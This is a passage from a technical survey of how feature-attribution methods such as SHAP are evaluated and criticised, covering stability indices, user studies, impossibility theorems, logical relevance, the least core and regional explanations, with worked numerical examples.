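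The result of a check also depends on its design. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified check on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing a check can be a good reason to distrust a method for that task, but a method can pass without being useful. For example, a method that turned the network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise.

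### Stability under small changes

Some researchers judge explanations by whether they stay the same when little else changes. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

Δ is the drift, the average distance between the scores before and after a small change. The change can be noise in the input, a redundant copy of a feature, further training of the model, or a step to the next moment in a time series. The index is 1 when the scores do not change.

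Sengupta and colleagues tested Deep SHAP and other methods on brain recordings, movement data from phones, and Norwegian electricity demand. With noisy inputs, Deep SHAP's drift was 0.95, 0.76 and 0.98, respectively, giving indices of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.51. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT drifted slightly more. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they reported the index only for Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.99 for noise, 0.81 for redundancy and 0.99 for further training. Its maps mainly highlighted edges, and the researchers concluded from the deletion curve that it overemphasized edges and textures.

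Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Random scores drifted less over time than Deep SHAP scores on all three datasets, so they count as more reliable on the index. Deep SHAP's drift after further training on the phone data is −0.29, even though drift is a distance and cannot be negative. That would make the index 1.41, above its supposed maximum of 1.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that always returns the same scores is useless even though it gets a perfect stability index, so they treat stability as necessary but not sufficient. Hase and Shen doubt that it is even necessary. If a small change to the input affects how the model behaves, the explanation should show this. Drift in the scores is clearly a fault when it comes from the explainer's own random sampling or when the model's behaviour has not changed, but the index does not distinguish these cases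 from a real change in the model's behaviour.

### Whether the scores help people decide

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested usefulness more directly, but with risk decisions instead of images. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they filled in missing features. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four most important features, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

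The table shows six of the eight versions. The accuracy column compares the odds of a correct decision with the odds when there was no explanation, and the confidence column does the same for higher confidence. The clarity column compares the odds of a "clear" rating with the average over all explanations. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Missing features are | Deletion area (lower is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
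|---|---|---|---|---|
| set to zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| set to their average | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| drawn together (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| drawn to fit the visible ones (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| drawn from cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Several versions made people more confident. Conditional removal had the largest effect, raising the odds of higher confidence by 58 percent. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

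Across all the reviews, none of the automatic measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Setting missing features to zero gave the best deletion result but the lowest clarity. Drawing them from cases with a chosen range of outputs gave the best insertion result and the most concentrated scores, but people found those explanations confusing too.

To make every version equally fast, the researchers trained a network to predict each one's scores, much as FastSHAP does. When missing features were set to zero, the network's top feature matched that of a long Kernel SHAP run 90 percent of the time. For conditional removal, it matched only 63 percent of the time, so participants often saw a different top feature from the one the definition would give. Some of the differences in clarity and confidence may therefore come from the approximation rather than the removal rule. The approximation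 is less likely to explain the finding about accuracy, since even the versions that the network predicted well did not help people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that the results may differ for images, where a person can see what a highlighted patch contains.

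## What one additive score per feature leaves out

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 when patches A and B are both hidden (filled with grey), 0.9 when only one is visible, and 0.5 when both are visible. Revealing either patch raises the output by 0.4 if the other is hidden and lowers it by 0.4 if the other is visible. These two effects average to zero, so both patches have a Shapley value of zero and look on a heat map as if the classifier ignored them.

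The exact score for each patch is zero, so a better estimate would not help. A different average would also give zero if it satisfied efficiency and symmetry. Efficiency requires the two scores to add up to the change from 0.5 to 0.5, which is zero, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the patches are interchangeable.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trace cancellation to the value function. This function is the expected output, which can fall as well as rise when we learn more about an input. Some Shapley scores for whole datasets instead divide up the share of the output's variance that the known features explain. That share never falls when we add a feature, so nothing can cancel, but these scores don't explain the output for a single photograph.

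### Scores for pairs of patches

One remedy is to score pairs as well as single patches. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare several of these interaction indices. In the Shapley–Taylor index, a patch's own score is its effect when all the others are hidden, and the score of a pair is

I_ij = Σ_S [2 / (M · C(M − 1, |S|))] · [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

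where S runs over all subsets of the other patches. With only A and B, S has to be empty and its weight is 1. Each patch scores 0.4, and the pair scores 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5, or −0.8. The total is still zero, but we can now see that each patch supports the class by itself and that together they undo each other's effect.

Scoring pairs makes the explanation much longer. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, too many to read or draw on one picture. The pair scores also include the effects of larger groups. If the output rises from 0 to 1 only when three particular patches are all visible, each of the three pairs among them scores 1/3, although no pair has any effect without the third patch. Separating the effect of every group would take 2^M numbers for M features.

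Baniecki and colleagues shorten the list by taking one patch at a time and measuring how much every other patch changes its score. A's score is 0.4 with B hidden and 0 with B visible, so their method splits the score of 0 into 0.4 from A alone and −0.4 from the influence of B. The same breakdown works for scores based on gradients or attention. For one patch of a photograph, it would give 196 numbers instead of thousands. It is hard to know which patch to break down, though, because readers of the heat map are least likely to ask about a patch with a score of zero.

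### Kumar and colleagues' critique

Kumar and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values have mathematical problems as measures of importance. They also argue that, even without these problems, Shapley values would not give people what they want from an explanation.

Critics begin their mathematical argument with missing features, calling the choice of removal rule "a catch-22". Marginal removal runs the model on impossible inputs, and Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the scores did not reveal the discrimination.

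Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but as Sundararajan and Najmi's example showed, the scores depend on which features we include. For instance, adding an exact copy of a protected characteristic to an audit can make the characteristic look less important. One proposed solution is to always reveal causes before their effects, so that a column determined entirely by the protected characteristic gets a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores would then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

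One argument, which draws on social science, is that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP instead compares the output with an average that may not correspond to any real case. For example, the duck classifier's average output is 0.5, although its output for every picture is either 0.1 or 0.9.

Kumar and colleagues also discuss a beetle whose wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. They see this preference as conflicting with dividing the credit among all three factors. However, if we count the outcome as 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and treat a missing factor as absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking matches people's preference, though the mutations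 together still get a third of the credit.

Their evidence on how people use the scores is harder to rebut. In a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented, yet relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later found that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

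In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) reply that most of the early criticisms, including this one, concern the results of existing software and not necessarily the theory. That is a fair answer to the objection about impossible inputs, since a good surrogate avoids such inputs. It does not answer objections that apply to exact scores, such as the one about the product model, in which every feature gets f(x)/d. A better answer to the product-model objection is that all the factors are equally necessary, so an equal division is reasonable, though it doesn't show which factor is unusually large.

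Other researchers defend SHAP by its record. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a paper that points to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and responds that popularity cannot establish rigour. SHAP's popularity does suggest that many scientists find the scores useful for generating ideas, but this is a lower standard than the one Kumar and colleagues apply.

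### The impossibility theorems

Kumar and colleagues also consider someone who wants to raise the score a model gives them. Suppose the model is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution, and this person has x = 1. Their score is 2 and the average score is 0, so x has a SHAP value of 2. Their score is already at its maximum, so raising x further would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive SHAP value that it would help.

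We can extend the example by adding two more models with the same average and the same output at x = 1:

| Model | SHAP value at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 2 − (x − 1)² | 2 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 2 + 2x − 2x² | 2 | 2 | 1.78 |

Raising x helps under the model 2x and hurts under the model 2 + 2x − 2x², but x has the same SHAP value in both. Suppose we use only this value to decide whether to raise x, and we raise it with probability p. We then choose correctly with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p, so on average across the two models we do no better than a coin toss.

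Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. They treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis about the model, for example about how income affects a predicted probability of loan default or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The theorems assume that the attribution method is linear and complete (also called efficient), as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, inferring the model's behaviour from the scores can be no better than random guessing.

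With marginal removal, a feature's SHAP score can take any value, however the classifier behaves near the image. To see why, take any classifier and add a function g that depends only on feature i and is zero for values close to the one in our image. The classifier behaves exactly as before on similar images, but the score of feature i falls by the average of g, which we can make any number we like. This requires a class of models rich enough to include such additions, and networks with ReLU units can represent functions like g.

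The theorems concern the worst case. They prove that the scores are no help for some models, but not that a typical trained network is one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues do, however, report finding the problem in neural networks trained on real data. The theorems also don't affect uses that follow directly from the scores' definition, such as dividing the difference between a given output and the average output among the features.

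For most other questions, we can test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that once the user has a definite question, simple repeated evaluations of the model can do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In the table, running the model at x = 1.1 answers the question. To test the watermark, we could add it to a few hundred photographs, remove it from others, and record how the probabilities change. But we need to know what to test, and a heat map may help us identify the watermark as a candidate in the first place.

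### Exact scores that favour irrelevant features

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Huang and Marques-Silva judge SHAP scores by a logical standard. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

One small classifier predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the rest, it predicts 7 for urban arts students, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for students in the sciences or humanities. All 12 combinations of features are equally common. For an urban honours student in the sciences, the classifier predicts 1. Honours status guarantees this prediction, so it is relevant and the other two features are irrelevant.

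The table shows what happens when we learn that she is an honours student:

| Already known | Average prediction | Average after learning of honours | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| urban | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| sciences | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/6 |
| urban, sciences | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to zero, so honours status has a SHAP value of zero. The SHAP values for being urban and studying science are 0.08 and −0.5. All three values are exact and the features are independent, so the zero does not come from sampling error or from correlation between features.

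Huang and Marques-Silva then change the predictions for arts students without honours from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2. The predictions for honours students stay the same, but honours status now scores 0.28 and ranks first, ahead of science at −0.22 and urban at 0.03. The explanation of one student's prediction therefore depends heavily on predictions for students quite unlike her.

They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no inputs, and more than 99 percent had at least one of the problems they defined. None had the extreme problem in the student example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. Létoffé and colleagues have since built examples of that kind with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem does not depend on having only a few possible predictions.

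#### A different value function

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change v, so that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that, with this v, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Honours status then scores 1, and the other two features score 0.

Checking such a guarantee is hard, so they also propose a milder version in which v(S) is the share of inputs matching x on S that get the same prediction. For the student, honours status scores 0.5 and the other features score zero. They tested this on six small decision trees by running a modified SHAP package on all 112 possible cases. The original package scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified one never did. But the milder version carries no guarantee, and it is the same as ordinary SHAP when a yes-or-no classifier predicts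 "yes".

For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues' program nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. They compared its five highest-ranked pixels with SHAP's on 20 images of handwritten digits, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.00. On tabular data, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially nothing in common, which fits the digit results better than some of the tabular ones. Comparing only the top five of 784 pixels is also a very strict test when neighbouring pixels carry similar evidence, and the comparison does not show which ranking is more useful.

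#### Whether logical relevance is the right standard

For models with numerical outputs, a feature's relevance depends on how large a difference in output we count as a change. Létoffé and colleagues use a model with two binary inputs that outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, the model outputs 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the SHAP values are 0 for the first input and 0.25 for the second.

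They treat two outputs as the same if the difference is at most δ, set δ to 0.5, and conclude that only the first input is relevant. But at that threshold, fixing the second input at 1 also guarantees the result, because the only possible outputs are then 1 and 1.5. Both inputs are therefore relevant, and each gets a repaired score of 0.5. Their conclusion requires a δ below 0.5, where the repaired scores are 1 and 0, so a tiny change in the threshold moves half the credit from one input to the other.

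A guarantee is also very hard to meet for photographs. Suppose every patch has some unusual filling that would change the label. Then only the complete set of patches guarantees the label, so each of the 196 patches scores 1/196. This is the same uninformative equal division that Kumar and colleagues criticised. Relaxing the guarantee to "nearly always" would avoid this, but it would bring back the averages that caused the problem in the student example.

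The repaired scores are also never negative, so we can't use them to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In the grey-filling example, each patch would score 0.5 if we required the output to stay at exactly 0.5. We could tell from these scores that both patches matter, but not that each raises the output by itself.

Logical relevance identifies what makes the student's prediction certain, while SHAP divides up the difference between her prediction of 1 and the average of 1.42. Her field of study does lower the expected prediction when her honours status is not yet known. The score of zero for honours status is harder to defend, because it results from two large effects in opposite directions. For this classifier, the size of a score is not a reliable measure of a feature's influence, even if the software computes it correctly.

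### The least core

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) define a contextual distractor as a region of a photograph that lowers the class's raw score when added to the otherwise complete image. The same region may raise the score when little else is visible. To give such regions less credit, they replace the Shapley value with the least core, another rule from game theory.

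The least core looks for scores that add up to v(everything) and give every group of patches at least what it achieves without the others. If this is impossible, it allows every group a shortfall of up to ε and makes ε as small as it can:

minimise ε, subject to Σ_{i in S} x_i ≥ v(S) − ε for every S

Here x_i is the score of patch i. Suppose patches A and B show a cat and patch D is a red marker. The raw score for "cat" is 0 with nothing visible, 1 with any single patch, 2 with D and one cat patch, 4 with both cat patches, and 3 with all three. D adds 1 when it is revealed first or second and subtracts 1 when it is revealed last, so its Shapley value is 0.33. In the least core, the smallest possible ε is 1, so A and B together must get at least 3 and D must get at least 0. Since the three scores sum to 3, D gets exactly 0. The split between A and B is not unique, since A can get anything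 from 1 to 2.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 to tell dogs, cats and birds apart, with a red marker on every dog image and on 30 percent of the cat images. In cat images, the marker raised the raw "cat" score when little of the cat was visible and lowered the score when most of the cat was visible. Across 100 cat images, the marker's Shapley value was usually higher than its least-core score.

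The researchers found similar regions in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, the fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core score of 0.85, although adding it to one view where most of the picture was already visible lowered the raw score from 9.00 to 7.80. For a flag on a flagpole, the Shapley value was 3.76 and the least-core score was 1.77. These cases show how the two rules differ but not how often, because the researchers kept only regions whose effect changed from positive to negative.

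We could also detect a distractor from its removal score, which is negative by definition. Computing that score takes one extra run of the classifier with grey filling. The least core has a constraint for every subset, so in practice we have to sample the constraints, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that sampling can make harmful regions harder to spot. They present the method as a complement to Shapley values. The least core would not help with the cancellation at the start of this section, because it also gives each patch zero when the two patches are interchangeable and the total is zero.

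### Regional explanations

The student's scores depended on predictions for very different students. Amoukou and Brunel find the same problem in a function that equals X1 + X2 when X6 is at most zero and X3 + X4 otherwise, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose X6 is negative, X1 is 0.2 and X3 is 1. The output does not use X3. But if we learn X3 before X6, the expected output rises by 0.5, because the function uses X3 in half of all cases. X3 therefore has a SHAP value of 0.25, while X1, which the output uses, has a value of 0.15.

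For each example, R-LOCO first measures how much the prediction error grows when a model lacks a given feature. It then groups examples with similar results and assigns each example its group's average. In the function above, examples with a negative X6 should be grouped together, and X3 would get almost no credit in that group.

In simulations with this function, 97 percent of the features that R-LOCO ranked highest were ones the output used, compared with 41 percent for SHAP and 53 percent for LIME. On a harder function with interactions, the figures were 67 percent for R-LOCO and 44 percent for both SHAP and LIME. The test counts a feature as important only if it appears in the formula that applies to the example. R-LOCO is designed to find those features, while SHAP is designed to include the other formula as well.

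Amoukou and Brunel used simulated data and tables. Their method would be difficult to apply to photographs, because it needs a separate model for each feature left out, and a patch in the upper left corner shows something different in every picture. Its scores also measure error, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

### Sparse isotonic Shapley regression

She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, changes the scale on which the scores add up. Instead of requiring v(S) to be close to the sum of the scores β_j in S, the method looks for an increasing function T such that

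T(v(S)) ≈ Σ_{j in S} T(β_j)

It learns T from the data and limits how many scores can differ from zero. In Lundberg and Lee's example, three men earned a dollar for each point of the highest score among them, and their Shapley values were 3, 2 and 0. If T raises its input to the 20th power, their individual scores of 5, 4 and 0 fit almost perfectly, because the 20th root of 5²⁰ + 4²⁰ is 5.003. These scores show what each man could earn by himself, but unlike the Shapley values, they don't add up to the $5 the men earned together.

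She tested the method on prostate cancer data, using eight measurements to predict tumour volume. Ordinary Shapley values ranked seminal vesicle invasion third, with more than 10 percent of the total importance. The new method gave it almost none, which agrees with standard statistical tests that find it adds little once the other measurements are known. Those tests are based on what a measurement adds after all the others, whereas Shapley values also count what it adds when it comes first, so the agreement does not prove that the Shapley ranking was wrong.

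These scores describe a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, not a single prediction. The method also needs v for every subset, which limits it to a small number of superpixels. It also cannot undo cancellation between patches. In the grey-filling example, v measured from the starting value of 0.5 is 0 with no patches, 0.4 with either patch alone and 0 with both. An increasing T would have to give each patch a positive amount and make the two amounts sum to zero, which is impossible.
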